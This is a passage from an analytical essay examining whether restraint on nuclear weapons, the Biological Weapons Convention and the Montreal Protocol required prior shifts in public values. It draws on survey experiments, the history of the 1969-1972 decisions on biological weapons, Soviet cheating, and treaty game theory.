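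Schwartz cites work by Lauren Sukin in which most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had made nuclear threats. In an earlier survey of Russians, by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, more people disapproved of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a war with NATO. They repeated the survey after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Russian politicians and commentators had been threatening nuclear strikes. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports that approval had not changed significantly, and that Russians disapproved about equally of nuclear use in a war over Crimea and in one over the Baltic states. Smetana and Onderco think the war made nuclear use seem more normal but also made people more afraid of NATO's response, and that the two effects may have cancelled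 out. If so, the disapproval Russians expressed in these surveys depends partly on deterrence.

### How firm these preferences are

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2026, reports experiments with 2,957 Americans recruited online in the autumn of 2024. Participants read a version of the Iran story in which the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers, and the nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians. Support for the strike rose with the number of soldiers it would save. But a substantial number of people supported even the larger strike to save 100 soldiers, a ratio of 20,000 Iranian deaths for each American life saved.

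The answers also depended on how the choice was presented. Some people who were appalled by a bomb that would kill 100,000 became willing to use it when it was offered alongside one that would kill two million. Reducing American deaths from 8,000 to none attracted more support than reducing them from 20,000 to 12,000, though both save 8,000 soldiers. Such details would not sway people with a settled rule against nuclear weapons or people who carefully weighed lives.

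The same experiments, however, found that these preferences were related to people's other views. They asked about eight other matters, including the death penalty, abortion, gun control and whether some people deserve to suffer, and each punitive or conservative answer predicted support for using the bomb. On a scale combining these answers, 68% of Republicans scored high, compared with 8% of Democrats. This pattern suggests that the preferences reflect lasting values, or at least a lasting political identity. A broad change in values might therefore make the public less willing to use nuclear weapons.

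Arguments can also reduce support for using nuclear weapons, though moral arguments do so less than warnings about safety. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), Sagan and Valentino showed Americans competing messages, as in a real debate. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an article from CISAC, Stanford University's security research centre, counterarguments cancelled most of the effect of most messages. The exception was the warning that an American strike might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which lowered support even after people had heard the reply. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. The most effective case for restraint thus appealed to something people already valued, the safety of Americans and their allies.

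### Do hypothetical scenarios measure anything real?

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes, and they built their own experiment around what Donald Trump had said about nuclear weapons during the 2016 presidential campaign. The scenarios can also influence respondents' answers. In the Libyan scenario, respondents read in a mock newspaper headline that the Joint Chiefs thought a nuclear strike would double the chance of success. It is hard to know how many were expressing a view about nuclear weapons and how many were deferring to generals.

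Support fell when other researchers changed what they told respondents. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded people of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians, fewer supported bombing the Iranian city. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells lowered support by vividly describing what a nuclear blast does to people. Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland point to ordinary polls in France, Britain and the United States that found fairly strong opposition to nuclear use. Battistelli and Farruggia found the same in Italy in January 2025, where 81% of 802 people said that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from others and always wrong to use, and only 10% thought their use could sometimes be appropriate.

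Sagan and Valentino reply that they chose scenarios in which a taboo would be needed, because a norm that holds only when nobody wants to break it restrains no one. Dill, Sagan and Valentino answer the charge that alarming stories make respondents too emotional by arguing that respondents may not be emotional enough. Nobody reading a mock article feels what Americans felt in 1945, so the surveys may understate how many would support a strike in a real war.

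This answers the complaint about emotion better than the complaint about information. A real crisis would bring more anger, but also opponents on television and the threat of retaliation, so the surveys could overstate or understate support for nuclear use. To reconcile the results, Battistelli and Farruggia sensibly suggest that ordinary polls record what people think in the abstract, while experiments record how they react to a particular emergency. The same people could give both answers, much as Americans in 1946 endorsed international cooperation in general but rejected it in particular cases. Even if true support is half what the Iran experiment found, about 30% of Americans would accept the killing of two million civilians. So a norm against nuclear use may be widespread among the public, but it is too weak and uneven to be a taboo.

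### Whether the public moves officials

Logan (2025) argues in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* that if the public is this permissive, non-use may depend on the restraint of elites. He thinks the public differs from security officials partly because most people know little about nuclear weapons and seldom think about them. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) also found substantial differences between British citizens and members of parliament in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*. But officials' restraint would be fragile if they simply followed the public in a crisis.

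Smetana, Sukin, Herzog and Vranka tested this directly in an experiment published in 2025, which Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* summarises. They surveyed 103 members of the British parliament, 406 British government employees and 420 American ones. The employees worked on policy, but few can have had any say over nuclear weapons. Each participant imagined being their country's national security adviser. In the main scenario, Iran ignores a public nuclear threat and attacks that country's bases with nerve agents, killing about 4,700 troops and 6,100 civilians. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81% opposed it.

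| Iran scenario | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American officials likely to advise a nuclear strike | 34% | 57% |
| British officials likely to advise a nuclear strike | 26% | 42% |
| British parliamentarians likely to advise a nuclear strike | 19% | 35% |
| American officials who thought the president likely to want one | 48% | 67% |
| British officials who thought the prime minister likely to want one | 37% | 59% |

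The effect on parliamentarians' own advice narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, probably because so few took part. When the enemy was North Korea and had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only among British officials. In a third scenario, where India threatened Pakistan, all three groups thought India was more likely to strike if its public was in favour.

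Public opinion can therefore influence what officials advise, at least in an experiment, but the influence is limited. The two invented polls changed the advice of only about one participant in five, even though they were further apart than real polls on such a question are likely to be. A third of the American officials leaned towards a nuclear strike even when told that four fifths of the public opposed it. The experiment also varied opinion on a single decision, so it did not directly test the effect of broad values. A vengeful public made officials readier to use the bomb, so public opinion can weaken restraint as well as strengthen it.

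### Restraint with a permissive public

The evidence counts against the claim that restraint requires a broad change in public values first. In 1958, Eisenhower estimated that about half of American opinion opposed his policy of relying on nuclear weapons. Surveys since 2010 suggest that the public would often accept a nuclear strike on a country unable to retaliate. Yet presidents of both parties left the weapons unused during the Cold War and have continued to do so since.

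A defender of the values-first view could reasonably argue that leaders' beliefs about the public's values mattered more than the values themselves. Dulles thought public opinion would not allow an atomic attack, and the 2025 experiment confirms that officials listen to polls. Tannenwald adds that peace movements did much to create the norm. But Dulles worried most about opinion abroad, and a norm that active minorities promote and officials adopt does not require most citizens to change their priorities. The modern surveys also cannot show what Americans would have accepted in 1953 or 1969, so the evidence that leaders showed restraint despite a permissive public is strongest for recent decades, when presidents have had the least reason to use the bomb.

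A more serious objection is that restraint has never been tested under the conditions the surveys describe. No president since Truman has told the public that one bomb would end a war and save 20,000 soldiers. In the Gulf, conventional weapons were enough. Korea came close to those conditions, but the war ended before Eisenhower had to choose. Vietnam is the best counterexample. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought that small nuclear weapons could have hit ports, bridges and railways decisively, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. Even there, using them risked a war with China, a risk that the Iran scenario leaves out.

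Eighty years without nuclear use is weaker evidence of restraint than it sounds, because there have been so few real tests. If governments had been seriously tempted on five occasions, each with a one in five chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all five would still be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The record shows that restraint can last for decades without a public that firmly rejects nuclear weapons, but not that it would survive a long and bloody war against an enemy that could not strike back.

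## The Biological Weapons Convention

American presidents did not use nuclear weapons after 1945 but kept thousands of them. In November 1969, however, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with Britain, the Soviet Union and dozens of other states. This was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Officials made nearly all the decisions that led to it, so it looks like a strong counterexample to the view that public values must change first.

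### How Nixon came to renounce biological weapons

The American army had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, mostly in secret. An accident with a chemical weapon drew public attention. In March 1968 a military jet sprayed VX, a nerve agent, in a test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and about 6,000 sheep died on nearby land. In 1969 Americans also learned that nerve gas had leaked from munitions on Okinawa and that the army stored more of it in West Germany. Newspapers reported that the military was testing biological weapons in the South Pacific. The Senate voted 91 to 0 to require health officials to review any plan to move lethal chemical or biological agents around the country or test them in the open air.

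The senators were responding to accidents at home and did not address the weapons themselves. As with fallout, people could object to nerve gas drifting over a ranch without changing their values. It is hard to say how many people knew or cared about biological weapons in particular, since most of the incidents involved gas.

The controversy probably helped to start a review. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for one in the spring of 1969, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the official documents. That October, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discussed the options with officials from the main agencies. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record that only the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a full biological arsenal.

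Kissinger summed up the case against keeping biological weapons for retaliation. The United States would be slow to detect a biological attack and respond to it, and a biological response would take time to make anyone ill. Nuclear weapons could deter such an attack anyway. A White House science official thought commanders would rarely choose a weapon with an incubation period and unpredictable effects. The Joint Chiefs' representative, Admiral Frank Vannoy, replied that such a weapon would work very well on civilians, but he also said the country had no militarily significant stock of lethal agents.

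By then the weapons worked, so these doubts were about whether they were useful. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the American programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had been arguing that a country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from showing poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute.

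Meselson briefed senators behind closed doors in April 1969 and wrote to Kissinger during the review. Some accounts have exaggerated his role. After the announcement, the New York Times called him Kissinger's close friend and neighbour. Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger that he would be glad if that were true, but he didn't even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits him with Nixon's decision, a few months after the announcement, to give up toxins (poisons that living things produce) as well. That is plausible, because officials were reportedly divided over whether toxins counted as chemical or biological. He probably mattered less to the main decision, since most of the agencies already opposed the Joint Chiefs.

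Morality came up briefly when Kissinger asked whether the United States would refrain on moral grounds from using biological weapons first, even if it could hide having done so. Ronald Spiers of the State Department answered that he could imagine using them first, almost as a strategic weapon, though he thought the country would then use nuclear weapons too. This exchange is poor evidence of a biological taboo by the test Tannenwald applied to nuclear weapons. Nixon publicly warned of global epidemics and harm to future generations in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). Even a purely selfish government could worry about epidemics, because they can spread back to the country that started them.

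Nixon's decisions on chemical weapons are the best evidence that officials, rather than the public, chose the outcome. He promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, but he kept the nerve gas. He also kept using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam despite years of protest. If public anger had decided the matter, he would have given up chemical weapons before biological ones.

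### From the renunciation to the treaty

In 1969 Britain proposed a convention against biological weapons alone. Most governments wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time, and only Canada had endorsed the British draft before Nixon did that November. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined treaty in March 1971. That August the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts, and the convention took effect in 1975.

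American officials knew they could not check whether anyone obeyed it. At the October meeting Vannoy said the United States had "zero capability" to detect a production plant without inspectors on site, and the CIA's representative agreed. He had already admitted that the agency had no information on Soviet exercises with biological weapons. When Kissinger asked whether Americans would mind such inspections themselves, Spiers said there would be "complications".

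Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that an agreement is unlikely when cheating is so hard to detect. But Richard Pedersen, a State Department official, explained at the meeting that if the United States was going to limit itself anyway, it could support the treaty for whatever it got in return.

The convention forbids states from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Whether a laboratory is legal therefore depends on what its owners intend, and a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax for a bomb. The convention created no organisation to carry out inspections. A state that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

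The convention is therefore a less decisive counterexample than it seems to the claim that values must change first. The United States gave up its biological weapons more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty cannot have caused the largest change in American behaviour. At most, it kept later presidents from restarting the programme. Nixon's decision shows that a government can abandon a class of weapons without a broad change in public values. But the United States acted alone, which is not international governance, and it had little use for the weapons it gave up.

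### Whether an old revulsion had already done the work

Defenders of the values-first view can also argue that values changed long before Nixon. Many societies have considered poison a dishonourable way to kill, and the Hague rules of 1899 forbade it in war. After the gas attacks of the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Its preamble cited the general opinion of the civilised world. Franklin Roosevelt used almost the same words about gas during the Second World War, as the National WWII Museum recounts, and the United States never used lethal gas in the Pacific. In the 1960s some American officers still thought the public would not accept gas warfare unless its attitudes changed fundamentally. On this view, Nixon could give up germ weapons easily because hardly anyone would defend them in public.

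Revulsion probably did make biological weapons easier to renounce, since a president who renounced tanks would have had a much harder time. But revulsion was at least as strong against gas, which had killed soldiers within living memory, and states did not agree to ban chemical weapons altogether until 1993. Unlike revulsion, the poor military value of biological weapons can explain why states banned them twenty years earlier.

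The revulsion also had not stopped Italy from gassing Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan from spreading plague in China, or the United States from building germ weapons for 25 years. The Protocol banned only use, and many states reserved the right to retaliate, so they could stockpile as much as they liked. Nixon asked the Senate to approve the Protocol in August 1970, but the Foreign Relations Committee refused to exempt tear gas and herbicides, according to Kissinger in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. This delayed U.S. ratification until 1975, half a century after the Protocol was written.

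These failures show that revulsion is not sufficient, but it may well have been necessary, alongside low military value. Still, the revulsion was limited to one way of killing. Many people in the 1940s loathed plague bombs but approved of burning cities, so the revulsion looks more like a norm than a public value. Counting it as a prior change in values would also make the values-first view less useful, since most new technologies do not provoke disgust.

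### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, had worked on biological weapons for decades before 1972 and greatly expanded the work after signing. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom did civilian work, but it also turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, as did the military's own laboratories.

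The first serious sign of a Soviet violation came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth and asked the Soviet government to explain, but could not force it to let anyone into the plant. The biologist Matthew Meselson thought for years that the meat story was plausible. He was not able to take a team to the city until 1992. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

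Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the convention and ordered it to stop. Russia agreed that year to let American and British experts visit suspect sites. The visits gradually stopped within a few years, and the experts never got into the military laboratories.

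An accident, a defector and the collapse of the Soviet state exposed about two decades of cheating on the convention, and the convention's own procedures played almost no part in exposing it.

### Could public values have prevented it?

Soviet citizens could not object to Biopreparat because they did not know it existed. Even if all of them had come to care deeply about foreigners in 1972, they would still have had no free press to report on the programme and no free elections in which to remove the leaders responsible. Different values could have mattered only among the people inside the programme, by leading more of them to refuse the work or reveal it. Pasechnik revealed it after many years, but hardly anyone else did while the Soviet Union lasted.

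Many of the insiders also believed they were keeping up with the other side. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans still had a programme and had hidden it better. A conscientious Soviet scientist who believed this could think of the work as defence. Inspections in both countries might have corrected the mistake. Even if he had felt more kindly towards Americans, he still would not have known what was going on in their laboratories.

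American voters had no more power over Soviet laboratories than Soviet citizens did. They could at most have demanded a treaty with inspectors, which Moscow would almost certainly have refused. They were better placed to restrain their own government. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. The stockpile was tiny beside the Soviet ones, but it came to light within six years because senators could demand documents and question officials in public. Senators arguably had these powers because Americans valued open government, but Americans had valued it long before 1969, so the case does not suggest that any new values were needed.

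### The failed protocol and the present talks

In 1995 the members of the convention began negotiating a protocol to add the verification measures it lacked. The 2001 draft would have made states declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected cheating. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the measures would probably miss a determined cheat and would put defence research and company secrets at risk. Other governments had complaints too, but most were willing to continue.

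In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Few events seem more likely to make the public care about biological weapons, but in December the American delegation still tried to end the negotiators' mandate permanently. The attacks may even have hardened its position by making secret defence research seem more urgent.

Governments returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. It met in August and December 2025 and in February and August 2026. Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress because the group works by consensus, so one government can block the whole report, and if it fails nobody has to honour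 the parts already agreed. Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to organise international cooperation, but it would leave verification to a further working group, so even full adoption would not bring inspectors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes a deep dispute over exports, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment and others want to keep the right to refuse exports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

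The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the convention, which now has 189 members, still has no way to verify compliance. Members will hold their next full review in 2027.

### What the convention changed

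The United States ended its biological weapons programme and has not restarted it, though this owes more to Nixon than to the convention. The convention failed completely with the Soviet Union, which expanded its programme while the treaty was in force. The treaty may even have helped to hide that programme by giving other governments a reason to be less vigilant. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, also made biological weapons in secret in the 1980s.

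The norm against openly having biological weapons has held. No government now claims a right to them, and governments that others accuse of having them, as the United States accuses Russia and North Korea, deny it. A government that violates the convention and denies it cannot display its weapons or openly threaten anyone with them, and it has to keep thousands of employees quiet.

CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. It probably contributed, but the drawbacks that Kissinger listed would have deterred many governments even without a treaty, and nobody can separate the two effects. The convention has lasted half a century because it requires very little of its members beyond a promise to comply, and the one serious attempt to require more collapsed in 2001. Its survival is therefore weak evidence about whether an intrusive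 ban could last with the values people have now.

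## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

In September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Protocol required its members to shrink, and later to close, a profitable industry. They did so, and every country now belongs. The environmental movement had spread through much of the rich world in the previous two decades, so of the successful agreements, this one looks most like the product of new public values.

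### From spray cans to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. By the early 1970s manufacturers were using them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are dangerous because they are so stable. They last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer and cataracts.

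American shoppers reacted before their government did. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after the warnings. The United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use at the time, so this made a real difference. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols.

The shoppers gave up very little, since pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. There was no comparable boycott of refrigerators or air conditioners, and by the mid-1980s these and other uses had pushed world CFC production back to about its 1974 level. People had learned of a danger and avoided it in the easiest way, which required no more change in values than the alarm over fallout had.

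Governments agreed in Vienna in March 1985 to cooperate on ozone research, but accepted no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly a third since the 1970s. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". Scientists did not have firm evidence that CFCs caused it until just after the Montreal Protocol was signed, so the negotiators relied on the theory that CFCs destroy ozone and on a worrying decline that might have had another cause.

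The 1987 limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but members tightened them repeatedly. *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), by IISD, a research institute that follows UN environmental talks, explains the rule that made this easier. Speeding up the schedule for a chemical already on the list takes only an "adjustment", which comes into force automatically, whereas adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which countries must ratify.

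| Year and place | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Rich countries to halve their production and use of five CFCs by about 1999 |
| 1990, London | Full phase-out of CFCs by 2000, more chemicals on the list, a fund for poorer countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | CFC phase-out in rich countries moved forward to 1996, a procedure for handling violations |
| 1997, Montreal | Licences for imports and exports |
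| 2016, Kigali | Cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

### Why the industry changed sides

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were harmful. It then spent a decade disputing the evidence, and largely gave up looking for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

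In 1986 DuPont and the main American industry association endorsed international limits on CFCs, for commercial reasons. An environmental group had sued the government to force a decision on CFCs, and American producers feared that Washington would restrict the chemicals while European rivals went on selling them. DuPont also thought it could develop substitutes within about five years. These would cost more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless governments made CFCs scarce. In March 1988, after the Senate had approved the Protocol unanimously and a scientific panel had found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

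The availability of substitutes, often given as the reason the Protocol succeeded, explains only part of its success. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were already available for aerosols, but those for refrigeration and electronics arrived mostly because companies expected regulation.

### What the agreement was worth to the United States

Sunstein argues that the American government supported the Protocol because it was an extraordinarily good bargain for Americans. He relies on estimates by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which counted benefits through 2165, including more than five million skin cancer deaths avoided.

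| | All members comply | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,363 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,342 |

The second column matters most for Sunstein's argument. Even if every other country had kept making CFCs, the United States would have gained about 65 dollars for each dollar it spent. Acting alone would still have paid off if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold. Sunstein concludes that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because cutting CFCs was its best choice whatever other countries did.

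Sunstein contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. One prominent estimate put Kyoto's benefits to the United States at $12 billion and its costs at $325 billion. Some studies under President Clinton found much lower costs, but few people believed them, even inside his administration. Sunstein notes that many Americans could not tell ozone depletion from climate change, yet their government led the world on ozone and never ratified Kyoto. General concern for the environment can hardly explain that difference. Such concern may still have been necessary for the ozone agreement, since Kyoto shows only that it was not sufficient.

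In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012) challenges Sunstein's use of the episode as a lesson in cost-benefit analysis. The dates give him some support, because the government settled its negotiating position in late 1986 and the EPA published its full analysis only after the signing. But in 1987, during a cabinet fight over the talks, White House economists did a similar calculation and found that the benefits of an agreement far exceeded its costs. Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, had reportedly suggested that Americans could wear hats and sunglasses instead, and newspapers ridiculed him. The economists' finding and the ridicule both probably helped the treaty's supporters win. Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who replied to a shorter version of Sunstein's article, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all.

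The EPA's estimate also depended on values. Most of the people it expected to save were not yet born, and how much they counted depended on the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of a benefit for each year of delay. A benefit of $1 billion a century from now counts as $138 million today at a rate of 2%, but as $3 million at 6%. Sunstein accepts that the government's fairly low rate implies some altruism towards future generations, though these were future Americans. The benefits were so far above the costs that a higher rate would probably not have reversed the decision.

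### How a trade penalty changes the best choice

The American calculation does not explain why other countries joined. Ozone loss is worst far from the equator and does most harm to people with pale skin, so countries such as India had less to fear from it. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* points out that several rich countries had begun to cut CFCs before the Protocol and needed it mainly to stop countries nearer the equator from taking over the CFC business.

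The economist Scott Barrett describes the general problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. All countries gain if all protect the ozone layer, but each gains even more by letting the others do it. There is no world government to make a country join a treaty or stop it from leaving, so the treaty has to make membership worthwhile.

An example in the style of Barrett, with invented numbers, shows how. Ten identical countries each decide whether to give up CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 5 and brings every country, including that one, a benefit of 2. If all ten give them up, each gets 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. If one country keeps using them while the other nine give them up, it gets 9 × 2 = 18. A country is better off by 3 if it keeps using CFCs, however many others give them up, so no country gives them up and each gets 0.

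Now suppose members refuse to trade in CFCs, or goods containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Each broken trading link leaves both countries 0.5 worse off.

| Other members | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 13 | 16 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 13.5 |

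Once nine other countries have joined, a country gets a payoff of 15 by joining and 13.5 by staying out. Joining is now its best choice, even though it values the ozone layer exactly as before and giving up CFCs still lowers its payoff by 5.

The ban works only once enough countries have joined. For N countries, where b is the benefit of one country's cut to each of them, c the cost of the cut and t the loss from a broken trading link, joining is better if the number of other members k satisfies

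k ≥ (N − 1)/2 + (c − b)/(2t)

Here the threshold is 7.5 other members, so a country does better by joining if it expects at least eight others to join, and otherwise by staying outside with the rest. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) likewise finds that tying trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do. The Protocol's drafters addressed this by delaying its start until at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it.

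A threat to stop trading is empty if the countries making it would rather not carry it out. Barrett argues that the protocol's members had reason to carry out theirs because of what economists call leakage. When some countries restrict CFCs, factories elsewhere can expand and sell to them, so members that kept trading with outsiders would lose business without saving the ozone layer. A trade ban protects both their business and the ozone layer. The prospect of a ban seems to have persuaded most governments to join, since hardly any country stayed out for long.

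More concern for foreigners could also have led countries to join. In the example without a trade ban, every country would join if it valued a gain to any other country at more than a sixth of an equal gain to itself. That is a modest amount of altruism, so better values might have solved the ozone problem, but a trade rule solved it without governments having to change their values.

### Paying the countries with least to gain

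A penalty alone can fail to bring in a country that gains little from the cuts. Suppose the tenth country gains only 0.2 from each cut instead of 2. With nine others inside, it gets 10 × 0.2 − 5 = −3 by joining and 9 × 0.2 − 9 × 0.5 = −2.7 by staying out, so it stays out. A harsher ban would make it join but leave it worse off than if the treaty had never existed. If the other nine pay its costs, it gets 2 by joining. Each of them pays about 0.56, gains 2 from the extra cut, and regains the trade it had lost with the tenth country.

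India and China were in roughly this position in 1987. They used few CFCs but expected to need hundreds of millions of refrigerators. Both joined only after the 1990 London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the fund's projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. Poorer countries also received a grace period of about ten years.

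Barrett thinks Kyoto failed largely because it had no such mechanism. In a later paper on climate treaties, he argues that covering every sector and every greenhouse gas in one agreement made Kyoto only as enforceable as its weakest part. Sunstein puts more weight on Kyoto's poor return for the United States. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because a trade penalty is easier to agree on when the largest economy already wants the treaty. Enforcement mechanisms were also the only design feature that showed promise in the 2022 review of treaties.

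### Results, and the mystery of CFC-11

The Protocol has 198 parties. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Ozone recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the last full scientific assessment, in 2022, which projected that if policies hold, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The level of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole appeared.

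A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, because unusual winds kept more of the polar air cold. The American weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) reports that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak, and that recovery is still on track for later this century.

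Some early cuts would have happened without the treaty if the United States really stood to gain by acting alone. But the treaty very probably changed what China and India did, and it gave companies everywhere a reason to invest in substitutes.

The most serious known cheating involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no new production since 2010. In 2018 scientists at NOAA and elsewhere announced that its concentration in the air was falling much more slowly than expected, and calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. Environmental investigators then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it. In 2019 another team used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile, the Chinese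 government had begun inspecting factories and closing illegal workshops. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year, and by 2019 they were roughly back to their earlier level.

As with atmospheric nuclear tests, the emissions drifted across borders and other countries' instruments detected them, so discovering the problem didn't require inspections of Chinese factories. It still took about six years. That delay was tolerable because a few years of illegal foam production only slightly slow the ozone layer's recovery, whereas a country that took six years to discover a rival's secret work on a decisive weapon could lose a war.

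This kind of verification needs instruments, and there are few in Africa, South America and much of Asia. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the recovery was disappearing as the network shrank. At Kigali, governments could not agree on how to run new stations. They also cannot yet explain a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Some emissions are legal, because the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% of these would escape, but Reimann, Western and colleagues find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that such industrial emissions are delaying recovery.

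Governments have also found it harder to agree on funding. During the talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that experts estimated poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new and $335 million is left over from the last round. Donors argued that the last round, of almost $1 billion, had far exceeded what countries could spend, and the leftover money gives that argument some support.

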